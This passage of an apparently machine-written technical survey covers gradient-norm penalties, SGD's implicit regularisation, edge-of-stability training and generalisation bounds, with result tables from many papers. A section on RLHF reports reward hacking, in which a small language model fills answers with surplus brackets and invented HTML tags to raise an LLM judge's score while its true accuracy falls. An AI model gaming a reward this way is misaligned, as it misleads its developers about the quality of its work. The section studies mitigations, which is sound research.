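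From $a=3$, $b=1$, gradient flow ends at a minimum with curvature 8.2. Gradient descent ends at a minimum with curvature 7.9 when the step size is 0.1 and 6.4 when it is 0.2. Flow on the modified loss ends at about 8.1 for both step sizes, so the formula gives the right direction but accounts for only about a third of the drop at 0.1 and a tenth at 0.2. The largest curvature at the starting point is 11.4, so the step size times this curvature is 1.1 and 2.3, well outside the range where the approximation is good.

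On some problems, larger steps cannot help. In the earlier example with training set −2 and 2, the hidden penalty cannot reduce the variance, so larger steps only loosen the SGLD bound.

### Tests of the hidden penalty

A larger step size changes many things besides the hidden penalty. To isolate the penalty, Smith and colleagues kept the step size at 1/512 and added the same term to the loss explicitly, with a coefficient in place of $\eta$. The best coefficient was 1/64, equal to the best step size without the added term. With the coefficient fixed at 1/64, a step size of 1/256 was best for both training and test accuracy, so steps larger than the best one for training no longer improved test accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that the hidden penalty accounts for the benefit of larger steps in this network. However, both sweeps used powers of two, so the values match only to the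 precision of that grid, and the derivation's main assumption fails in this setting.

Networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar test accuracy whenever the ratio of step size to batch size, $\eta/b$, was the same, as long as the batches were not too large. With the step size fixed and the explicit penalty varied instead, test accuracy was similar whenever the ratio of the penalty's coefficient to $b$ was the same.

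The same prediction about $\eta/b$ follows from an older account, which treats SGD as a noisy process with temperature $\eta/b$ and attributes the better generalisation to the noise. Smith and colleagues distinguished between the two accounts by taking $n_s$ small steps on each batch before drawing the next. If the small steps add up to $\eta$, the noise is the same to first order, but the hidden penalty is $n_s$ times weaker. They trained a larger residual network for 400 epochs, choosing the step size separately for each setting. Test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent with ordinary SGD to 88.8 per cent with 16 steps per batch, despite 16 times as many updates.

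This result is evidence against batch noise as the main cause. It also weakens the case for explaining SGD with the stochastic differential equation that Wang and Mao used in 2022, which replaces injected noise with batch noise. It is weaker evidence for the penalty, because repeated steps on one batch also lower the largest stable step size, and other effects of finite steps weaken at the same time.

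### Large steps early in training

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar prediction from stability instead of backward error analysis. In many networks, the curvature of the loss rises quickly at the start of training. Along the most curved direction, let $a$ be the average curvature and $s^2$ its variance between examples. On a quadratic loss, SGD stays stable in that direction only if

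$$(1-\eta a)^2+\frac{\eta^2s^2(n-b)}{b(n-1)}\le1.$$

When $n$ is much larger than $b$, this simplifies to $a+s^2/(ab)\le2/\eta$, where $a$ is the curvature and $b$ is the batch size. A larger step size lowers the right side and a smaller batch raises the second term on the left, so either change lowers the maximum curvature allowed. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the moment when training reaches this limit the break-even point. They assume that gradients vary most in the direction where the loss curves most, and that this variance rises with the curvature. A limit on curvature then also limits the gradient variance in that direction.

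They tested the prediction on image and text classifiers. When they raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 in a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance peaked at 0.68 instead of 3.30. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian peaked at 26 instead of 211, close to the respective full-batch limits of 20 and 200. The peaks came early, near 60 per cent training accuracy. At the same training accuracy, the gradient covariance was still larger with the smaller step size, so the difference did not arise simply because that run had made less progress.

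Smaller batches had a similar effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained with batches of 10 and of 100, and measured the total gradient variance in both cases using batches of 128. Its largest value during training was 5.56 for batches of 10 and 10.86 for batches of 100. Training with small batches thus leads to parameters where the gradient varies less from example to example. At a fixed batch size, this roughly halves the variance of a batch gradient, but averaging over a tenth as many examples multiplies it by ten.

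The covariance result also held for the language model BERT on a text-classification task and for a large image network on ImageNet. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test whether the lower variance improves generalisation.

### What this does to the bounds

The measurements allow a rough check of whether the gradients change enough to offset the larger steps. Suppose the total gradient variance and the Hessian trace fell in the same proportions as the two largest eigenvalues, by factors of 4.9 and 8.0 respectively. The table shows how the bounds would then change when the step size rises tenfold at a fixed batch size. It uses the variance bound of Negrea and colleagues for SGLD and the cube-root bound for SGD, leaving out differences between runs.

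| Bound | Held fixed | Factor if gradients and curvature do not change | Factor with the assumed reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Noise $\sigma$, number of steps | 10 | 4.5 |
| SGLD | Noise $\sigma$, training time $\eta T$ | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| SGLD | Inverse temperature, training time $\eta T$ | 1 | 0.45 |
| SGD | Number of steps | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| SGD | Training time $\eta T$ | 1 | 0.29 |

Larger steps can tighten or loosen a bound, depending on what the experimenter holds fixed. When steps are ten times larger, the cube-root bound falls by about 70 per cent if training takes a tenth as many steps, but rises by about 40 per cent if the number of steps stays the same. The assumed reductions are probably too large, because stability limits the largest eigenvalues most directly and the totals may fall less. The SGLD rows also use measurements from networks trained without injected noise.

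The sweep by Smith and colleagues is hard for the bounds to explain, because every run had the same number of epochs and therefore the same number of steps. Making the step size 16 times larger multiplies the expression inside the cube root by 256, so the bound tightens only if the dispersion times the trace falls by a factor of more than 256. Extending the trend from Jastrzębski and colleagues gives a factor of about 80, so the bound would still rise by nearly half, even though the measured accuracy gap shrank. The hidden penalty explains part of this conflict, but the theorem takes the path as given, and its bound may still put these runs in the wrong order.

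### Full-batch training with SGD's penalty added

If SGD generalises well because of its hidden penalty, full-batch training should do equally well when that penalty is added explicitly. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128 and reached 95.70 per cent validation accuracy after 117,000 steps. They then trained with all 50,000 images in every step and changed one thing at a time.

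| Full-batch training | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty added, blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 94.70 |
| Blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 94.97 |
| Step size doubled, blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Geiping and colleagues added the SGD penalty derived above, computing it over fixed blocks of images. Training therefore used no random batches, though it still used random crops and flips. A penalty on the full-batch gradient norm alone would not have included the differences between the blocks' gradients.

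Longer training and clipping recovered about 18 points of the original 20-point difference without the penalty. Clipping kept training stable by shortening the longest steps. With clipping, the training loss was similar to SGD's, but the validation error was still about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for SGD. Closing the remaining two-point gap is therefore an improvement in generalisation rather than in fitting the training data.

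It is unclear how much of those two points comes from the penalty and how much from the larger steps. Doubling the step size without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.85 to 93.75 per cent. Doubling it with the penalty raised accuracy, but the penalty's coefficient was $\eta/4$, so this also doubled the penalty. Adding the penalty to SGD changed accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, within the variation between runs. This would be expected if SGD already has nearly as much of this penalty as it can use.

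Simple injected noise was a poor substitute for small batches. With SGD's settings, adding Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient reduced accuracy from 75.42 to 61.41 per cent at the one noise level in the comparison, while noise proportional to the gradient raised it to 79.25. The recipe with the penalty slightly beat the SGD baselines on two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet. Without data augmentation, it reached 89.17 per cent on ResNet-18, compared with 84.32 for SGD with default settings and 90.07 for SGD after Geiping and colleagues retuned it.

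### Training at the edge of stability

The hidden-penalty formula requires $\eta a$ to be well below 1, but full-batch training often leaves that range. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the training loss, tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. In the sharpest direction $\eta a$ is then about 2, and the first table shows that gradient descent and the modified flow behave completely differently at that value.

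*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the hidden gradient penalty with one on curvature. Write the parameters as a smooth path $\bar w$ plus an oscillation $\delta$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Expanding the gradient around the path and averaging over the oscillation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(\bar w+\delta)]\approx\nabla F(\bar w)+\frac12\nabla\langle\Sigma,H(\bar w)\rangle,$$

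where $\langle\Sigma,H\rangle$ adds up the curvatures, each weighted by the size of the oscillation in its direction. The oscillations push the smooth path towards lower curvature, and they grow just enough to keep the sharpness from passing $2/\eta$. The paper calls this smooth path the central flow. In small versions of six architectures, the central flow stayed much closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. It became less accurate at larger step sizes and with activation functions that have sharp corners, such as ReLU.

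The change of mechanism matters for the bounds because oscillations at the edge of stability enlarge the gradient. An oscillation of length $\|\delta\|$ in a direction of curvature $2/\eta$ adds a gradient of length $2\|\delta\|/\eta$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, an oscillation of length 0.05 adds a gradient of length 1. A run can therefore have large full-batch gradients while its large steps hold down the curvature. The trajectory term of a bound based on gradient norms would then grow while the flatness term shrank, which is one possible explanation for the opposite movements that Wang and Mao saw. A penalty on the gradient norm may therefore imitate moderate steps reasonably well but imitate steps at the edge poorly.

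*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the central flow a firmer theoretical basis by deriving it as a formal limit of gradient descent for losses of the form $g+\varepsilon h$, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Taking the step size to zero instead would give ordinary gradient flow. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) builds on the finding that, in SGD, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles at $2/\eta$. The sharpness of the full training loss stays lower, and the paper offers an explanation for the difference.

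None of this establishes that lower curvature causes better generalisation. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) describes the link between the two as a correlation. Large steps can also help by speeding up training, without leading to a better solution. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves this speed-up for a problem with a single minimum, where every convergent step size leads to the same model. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, readers could mistake such a speed-up for regularisation unless the researchers also report the training loss.

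Papers are even harder to compare because authors disagree about which step sizes count as large, as *Flatland* (2026) points out. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) questions whether properties of a single final solution can explain generalisation in this regime. It studies the set of parameter values that training keeps moving among, and ties generalisation to the dimension of that set, which is lower than the number of parameters. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers a simpler continuous model of full-batch training at the edge, but leaves open whether anyone can use it to prove that large steps regularise, even in tractable problems.

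## Experiments that penalise the parameter gradient

Smith et al. and Geiping et al. added explicit gradient penalties to test explanations of SGD. In most later experiments, researchers added the penalties to improve accuracy and justified them by flatness, not by how much information the parameters contain about the training data.

### The penalised loss and its gradient

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimise

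$$F(w)+\lambda\|\nabla F(w)\|,$$

where $F$ is the training loss and $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs the gradient of this sum, and so the derivative of the norm. The norm is the square root of $\sum_i(\partial_iF)^2$. Its derivative with respect to the parameter $w_j$ is $\sum_i\partial_j\partial_iF\,\partial_iF/\|\nabla F\|$, which is one entry of the Hessian $H$ multiplied by the unit vector $v=\nabla F/\|\nabla F\|$. The full gradient is therefore

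$$\nabla F+\lambda Hv.$$

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, but training needs only its product with one vector. That product describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$, so two gradients a short distance $r$ apart give an estimate:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla F(w+rv)-\nabla F(w)}{r}.$$

With $\alpha=\lambda/r$, the penalised gradient becomes a weighted average of two ordinary gradients,

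$$(1-\alpha)\nabla F(w)+\alpha\nabla F(w+rv).$$

Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch and compute its gradient $g_1$ at the current parameters $w$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $r$, to $w+r\,g_1/\|g_1\|$.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ of the same batch at that point.
4. Return to $w$ and subtract $\eta\,[(1-\alpha)g_1+\alpha g_2]$.

The distance $r$ must be small for the approximation to hold, but if it is too small, the two gradients are so close that rounding errors make their difference inaccurate.

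Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with its minimum at the origin. At the point $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(10,1)$, and a penalty with $\lambda=0.04$ adds about $(0.40,0.004)$ to it. The update grows by 4 per cent in the steep direction and 0.4 per cent in the shallow one.

Setting $\alpha=1$, so that $\lambda=r$, gives sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance $r$ of the current parameters. To first order, the worst point in that neighbourhood lies straight uphill, at $w+rv$. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, expand the loss there as

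$$F(w+rv)=F(w)+r\|\nabla F(w)\|+O(r^2),$$

which is the penalised loss again. SAM ignores the fact that the direction $v$ itself depends on $w$, and steps along the uphill gradient alone. The method of Zhao and colleagues keeps the same two gradients but lets the user choose $\lambda$ and $r$ separately.

They justify the penalty by arguing that the loss can change over a short distance by at most that distance times the largest gradient norm along the path, so a neighbourhood where all gradients are small is flat. But the penalty is zero at every minimum, flat or sharp, so it can lead to a flatter one only by affecting training before the parameters reach a minimum.

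### Accuracy on image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues first tuned plain training, then chose $r$ for SAM from five values, then searched over $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives mean test error with basic data augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and the much larger ImageNet. WideResNet is a residual network with wide layers, and a vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns the relations between them.

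| Network and dataset | Plain training (%) | SAM (%) | Tuned penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 5.24 | 4.88 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer ViT-S16, CIFAR-10 | 14.55 | 13.91 | 13.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

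Compared with plain training, the penalty raised WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.47 to 97.48 per cent and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.36 to 77.13 per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of five runs and the ImageNet figures of three, and both gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

The evidence for an advantage over SAM is weaker. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SAM alone gives about three-quarters of the improvement over plain training, and the penalty was tuned over nine extra settings. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues tried only $\alpha=0.7$ and $0.8$, so picking the better setting affects the result less. Both methods need two gradients per step, so they use about twice as much computation as plain training for the same number of epochs.

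The older VGG16 network without batch normalisation was an exception. Its training often failed, especially with SAM. On CIFAR-100 with cutout, which masks a square of each image, plain training had the lowest error at 26.98 per cent, compared with 27.07 for the penalty and 27.13 for SAM.

For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the best values of $\alpha$ were around 0.7 or 0.8, and stronger penalties did harm. At $\alpha=2$ the gradient norm fell almost to zero as soon as training began. For values between 1.1 and 1.5 it held steady for a while, then collapsed within a few epochs, and the test error rose as soon as the collapse started. A network stuck at a poor stationary point also has a tiny gradient, and it may have a tiny generalisation gap because it has learned little from its training data. With negative $\alpha$, which rewards large gradients, training never converged.

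### Why the approximation beats the exact penalty

If the small gradient norm is what helps, then computing the penalty's gradient exactly should work at least as well as approximating it. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, tested this with a penalty on the squared norm, $\frac\gamma2\|\nabla F\|^2$, whose gradient is $\gamma H\nabla F$. (It acts like the plain norm penalty with $\lambda=\gamma\|\nabla F\|$, so it fades as the gradient shrinks.) They compared three ways of computing $H\nabla F$:

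- The forward difference, $\frac1\varepsilon[\nabla F(w+\varepsilon\nabla F)-\nabla F(w)]$, looks uphill.
- The backward difference, $\frac1\varepsilon[\nabla F(w)-\nabla F(w-\varepsilon\nabla F)]$, looks downhill.
- Double backpropagation differentiates the gradient computation itself and gives the exact product.

For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, computing an ordinary gradient takes about $3L$ matrix multiplications, while training takes $6L$ with either finite difference and $9L$ with double backpropagation. In residual networks, the forward difference ran more than twice as fast as double backpropagation and was more accurate.

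| Network and dataset | Forward (%) | Backward (%) | Exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, augmented | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

These are the best test accuracies over all settings, and the forward difference has an extra setting, $\varepsilon$, that the exact method lacks. The backward difference also has this setting but gained nothing from it on ResNet-18. With $\gamma$ fixed, the forward difference with a large $\varepsilon$ still beat the exact method by more than the variation between runs. Its accuracy peaked near $\varepsilon=0.1$.

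A finite difference multiplies the gradient by the average Hessian along a short line. On a quadratic loss the Hessian is constant, so the forward difference, the backward difference and the exact product agree. For the loss $w^4/4$ at $w=1$, the exact product is 3, while with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the forward difference gives 3.31 and the backward difference 2.71. Where the curvature increases uphill, the forward difference gives a larger penalty step than the exact product, and the backward difference gives a smaller one.

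All three methods nominally minimise the same penalised loss, so part of the benefit must come from the gradient some distance from the current parameters, which the norm at those parameters does not capture. The best results were close to $\gamma=\varepsilon$, where the update reduces to SAM without the division by the gradient norm. This is evidence that small gradients are not the whole cause of the benefit, though they may be part of it.

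Since the gradient norm is zero at every perfect fit, Karakida and colleagues also asked which fit the penalty selects. They analysed a model that predicts $\langle w_+^2-w_-^2,\,x\rangle$, with each square taken entry by entry. When many coefficient vectors fit the data, the scale $s_0$ of the starting parameters decides between them. A small scale leads to a sparse solution, with few large coefficients, and a large scale spreads the weight over many. For a small penalty, training ends where unpenalised training would have ended from the scale

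$$s_0\exp\big(-\gamma(c_0+\varepsilon c_1+\varepsilon^2c_2)\big),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are never negative. The forward difference thus strengthens the preference for sparse solutions, and the backward difference, with negative $\varepsilon$, weakens it. In a regression task with 100 inputs and 50 examples, a moderate forward step gave sparser solutions and a lower test loss, while too large a step made training diverge. The true coefficients in that task were sparse, so the preference was bound to help.

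The same forward difference is hidden in a method called flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. One step up followed by one step down changes the parameters by

$$-\eta\,[\nabla F(w+\eta\nabla F)-\nabla F(w)],$$

which is a pure penalty step with $\varepsilon=\gamma=\eta$. When Karakida and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with flooding, larger step sizes led to smaller final gradients, as this formula predicts.

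### Which part of the curvature matters

Dauphin and colleagues looked inside the Hessian. If a network has outputs $z$, and $J$ contains their derivatives with respect to the parameters, then

$$H=J^\top H_zJ+\nabla_zF\cdot\nabla_w^2z,$$

where $H_z$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature that would remain if the network were linear in its parameters. Dauphin and colleagues call the second part the nonlinear modelling error. It records how $J$ itself changes, weighted by the current errors, and it vanishes when the network fits every example.

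In the earlier model that predicts $abx$, with $x=y=1$, the gradient at $a=3$, $b=1$ is $(2,6)$. The Gauss–Newton part turns this into $(20,60)$, which has the same direction, and the nonlinear part adds $(12,4)$, which changes the direction of the step.

Much of the nonlinear part depends on the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative is zero except at the corner, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, has a non-negligible second derivative over a range of inputs. Without a penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with either function. Adding an exact gradient penalty improved the GELU network for coefficients up to 0.1 but made the ReLU network worse over a similar range.

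Dauphin and colleagues then changed only the second derivative that the software uses, which left the networks' outputs and ordinary gradients unchanged. ReLU with an artificial second derivative almost matched GELU, and GELU with its second derivative set to zero did as badly as ReLU. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account of the penalty, because the artificial derivative improves accuracy while making the update a less accurate gradient of the norm.

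SAM worked with both activation functions, presumably because its finite step crosses the corners that a pointwise derivative misses. Karakida and colleagues used ReLU in their first two networks, so the missing curvature may partly explain why the exact method did poorly there. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the backward difference also crosses corners and did no better than the exact method on ResNet-18.

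Another experiment is relevant to the flatness term in the bounds for SGD. Wang and Mao proposed penalising the rise in loss under random perturbations, which to second order penalises the trace of the Hessian. Dauphin and colleagues found that random perturbations and a penalty on the full trace brought little improvement, while penalising only the trace of the Hessian's Gauss–Newton part raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The two traces are equal once a network fits its data perfectly, so a bound that contains only the final trace cannot explain why one of these penalties works better.

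The gradient penalty can also limit curvature through stability, which gives the flatness argument a mechanism it otherwise lacks. On the loss $\frac12aw^2$, a squared penalty with coefficient $\gamma$ makes gradient descent behave as if the curvature were $a+\gamma a^2$. Training is stable only if this sum is below $2/\eta$. With learning rate $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the largest stable curvature falls from 200 to 40. Gradient descent then moves away from a minimum with curvature 100, even though the penalty is zero there.

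Dauphin and colleagues use the same quadratic to compare the penalty with a larger step size. When $\eta a$ is small, two penalised steps with $\gamma=\eta/2$ have nearly the same effect as one plain step of size $2\eta$. At $\eta a=0.1$, the two penalised steps multiply $w$ by 0.801 and the plain step multiplies it by 0.800. At $\eta a=0.5$, the factors are 0.14 and 0. Networks often train with $\eta a$ of order 1, where the match is poor.

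### Adaptive optimisers and warm-up

Adam divides each coordinate of its step by a running estimate of the gradient's size in that coordinate. Early estimates are based on few gradients, so practitioners usually use warm-up, which means starting with a tiny step size and raising it gradually. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019) found that in a translation model trained without warm-up, the distribution of gradients became distorted towards small values within 10 updates.

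Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, trained vision transformers of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using Adam and a similar optimiser, RMSProp. The penalty lowered the test error in all 12 comparisons without warm-up, and in eight of the 12 with warm-up. Of the four failures, two were negligible and one was within the variation between runs. In the fourth, which used the largest transformer on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the error rose from 10.83 to 12.36 per cent.

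They tried three remedies: raising $r$ and $\lambda$ together during warm-up, raising only $\lambda$, and leaving the penalty out until warm-up ends. The third usually worked best and saves computation. The table shows test errors with Adam; CaiT and Swin are other kinds of vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | No penalty (%) | Penalty throughout (%) | Penalty after warm-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
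| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 12.07 | 12.40 | 10.68 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 10.83 | 12.36 | 9.42 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 36.70 | 36.65 | 35.75 |
| CaiT-S12, CIFAR-10 | 10.59 | 12.34 | 8.94 |
| CaiT-S12, CIFAR-100 | 39.15 | 36.41 | 35.16 |
| Swin-Tiny, ImageNet | 23.43 | 22.34 | 21.58 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to Adam's estimates of gradient size. In the affected runs, the gradient norm was already falling early in training, and the penalty made it fall faster. When gradients shrink quickly, the first few dominate the running average. For example, if the variance of independent Gaussian gradients halves at every step, ten of them determine the average size only about as precisely as three gradients of equal variance would. Adam's adaptive step sizes then vary more, which the paper proves for gradients whose variance decays exponentially.

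The remedy's success supports the view that timing matters, but the proposed mechanism is less certain. It should also apply without warm-up, yet the penalty always helped there. The penalty's effect also differed between datasets, with all four CaiT networks doing worse on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100. Finally, the proof weights all past gradients equally, whereas Adam gives older ones less weight.

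In *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026) obtained mixed results with natural-gradient optimisers, which rescale each step using an estimate of curvature. They fine-tuned an image model and the language model RoBERTa. Their explicitly penalised optimiser beat the unpenalised one on seven of the eight text tasks but on only two of the five image datasets. Its accuracy was 88.2 per cent against 89.3 on CIFAR-100, and 91.2 against 93.1 on a dataset of pet photographs. On one of the text tasks, which tests inference, three of the optimisers have reported accuracies of 97 to 99 per cent, which look implausibly high beside 85.5 per cent for a standard variant of Adam. In the update that Dash and colleagues give, the penalty amounts to a constant added to the curvature estimate. The unpenalised optimiser also adds such a constant, typically a smaller one, so the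 comparison may partly be a test of the constant's size.

### The penalised quantity and the bounds

These papers define the penalty on the whole training loss, but most of their experiments compute it on one batch at a time. In image classifiers at ordinary batch sizes, the squared norm of the batch gradient is almost entirely variance. A batch penalty therefore acts mainly on gradient variance, which is the quantity in the better bounds, whereas a penalty on the full-batch norm would not.

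That is a closer match between theory and practice than the flatness argument suggests, but still an incomplete one. None of the experiments injects noise, so the SGLD theorems do not cover them. The virtual-noise bounds could cover penalised SGD, but they would depend on the dispersion of the updates used in training, $(1-\alpha)g_1+\alpha g_2$. As in the earlier two-example problem, a penalty can make these updates larger and more dispersed even as it steers training towards smaller gradients.

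If WideResNet fits its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with and without the penalty, its test error roughly equals its generalisation gap, and the penalty cut that gap by about 29 per cent. For Wang and Mao's cube-root bound to fall by the same proportion, the product of the summed dispersion and the Hessian trace would have to fall by about 64 per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured gradient norms and test errors, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

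The link is even weaker with Adam. Because Adam divides by the recent gradient size, halving every gradient leaves its updates almost unchanged. A penalty can therefore shrink the gradients without shrinking the updates, which carry information about the data into the parameters.

### Training language models against imperfect rewards

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer it produces. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, a fixed rule, or another language model acting as judge, and it usually only approximates what the developers want. A model that learns to exploit errors in the reward can score higher while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. The usual way to limit this is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's distribution of answers close to the one it had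 before reinforcement learning.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared norm of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. They computed it with the forward difference, reused the same sampled answers for both gradients, and clipped the intermediate gradients for stability. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. AlpacaFarm contains general instructions and is scored by how often the model's answer beats a reference answer, while GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and is scored by correct answers.

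| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, preference model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, preference model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, preference model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
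| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The GSM8K results with a model as judge are the most convincing, because correct answers provide a check that is independent of the reward. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model's score from the judge rose sharply as it learned to fill its answers with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, while its true accuracy peaked early and then declined. The results for this model average three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, so the gradient penalty's lead of nearly 17 points over the KL penalty is well beyond chance. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences on which the reward was based and judged the final answers, so those win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

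The penalty also helped when the reward was a reliable rule. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent. Without the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problem categories reached 15.2 per cent after 250 steps and fell to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving slightly. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2 per cent.

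In the MATH runs, the penalty lengthened each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so a whole training step became only about 1 per cent longer. In supervised training, which has no generation step, the second gradient roughly doubles the computation.

Ackermann and colleagues justify the method by flatness in three steps. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima of the expected reward. At a flat maximum, similar answers rarely receive very different rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, then any pair with a large difference in the approximate reward must reflect an error. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most $m$, and a share $P$ of the pairs that the model produces are similar answers whose approximate rewards differ by more than $K>m$. With $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the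 function that converts a reward difference into a probability of preference, the reward model's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,[s(K)-s(m)]^2P.$$

For $K=2$, $m=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, this is 0.013 nats.

Some of the measurements fit the argument. In the GSM8K runs, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. In a separate experiment on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues repeatedly reset the reference model used in the KL penalty. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and later fell, and the sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it. But all three changed as training progressed, so this correlation does not show that one caused the others.

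The information-theoretic bounds do little to explain these results. They limit the difference between a model's loss on training examples and its loss on new examples from the same distribution, whereas reward hacking is a difference between the approximate reward and the true reward. A model could earn the same approximate reward on new questions as on the training questions, and so have no generalisation gap, while giving wrong answers to both.

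Ackermann and colleagues describe limits to the flatness argument. Its proof assumes continuous answers with Gaussian randomness, while language models generate discrete words. It also requires a measure of distance between answers, but in mathematics the true reward may jump when a single digit changes. The penalty also does not protect against a maximum of the approximate reward that is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter one, but they warn that in such a case the penalty could encourage reward hacking and a low gradient norm would be misleading.

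## Experiments that clip gradients or reduce their variance

Clipping shortens the updates, and some penalties act on the differences between examples' gradients. These methods affect the quantities in the bounds more directly than a gradient-norm penalty, which changes the gradients only indirectly and can lengthen the updates. They can also narrow the generalisation gap just by making the model fit its training data less well, so test accuracy needs to be checked separately.

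### Clipping when memorisation begins

Wang and Mao saw gradient variance rise when networks began to memorise wrong labels, and they based a clipping rule on this rise. The rule stores a gradient norm $G$. From a chosen starting step onwards, each update runs as follows.

1. Compute the batch gradient $g_B$.
2. If $\|g_B\|\le G$, leave the gradient alone and lower $G$ to $\|g_B\|$.
3. If $\|g_B\|>G$, shorten the gradient to length $\alpha G$, with $\alpha=0.1$.
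4. Take the usual SGD step.

Clipping can also start automatically, in the first epoch whose average gradient norm exceeds that of the epoch before.

The stored norm $G$ can only fall. If it starts at 2 and the next four batch gradients have norms 2, 1, 2 and 3, SGD uses gradients with norms 2, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. One batch with an unusually small gradient therefore makes most later steps at least ten times shorter, and training almost stops.

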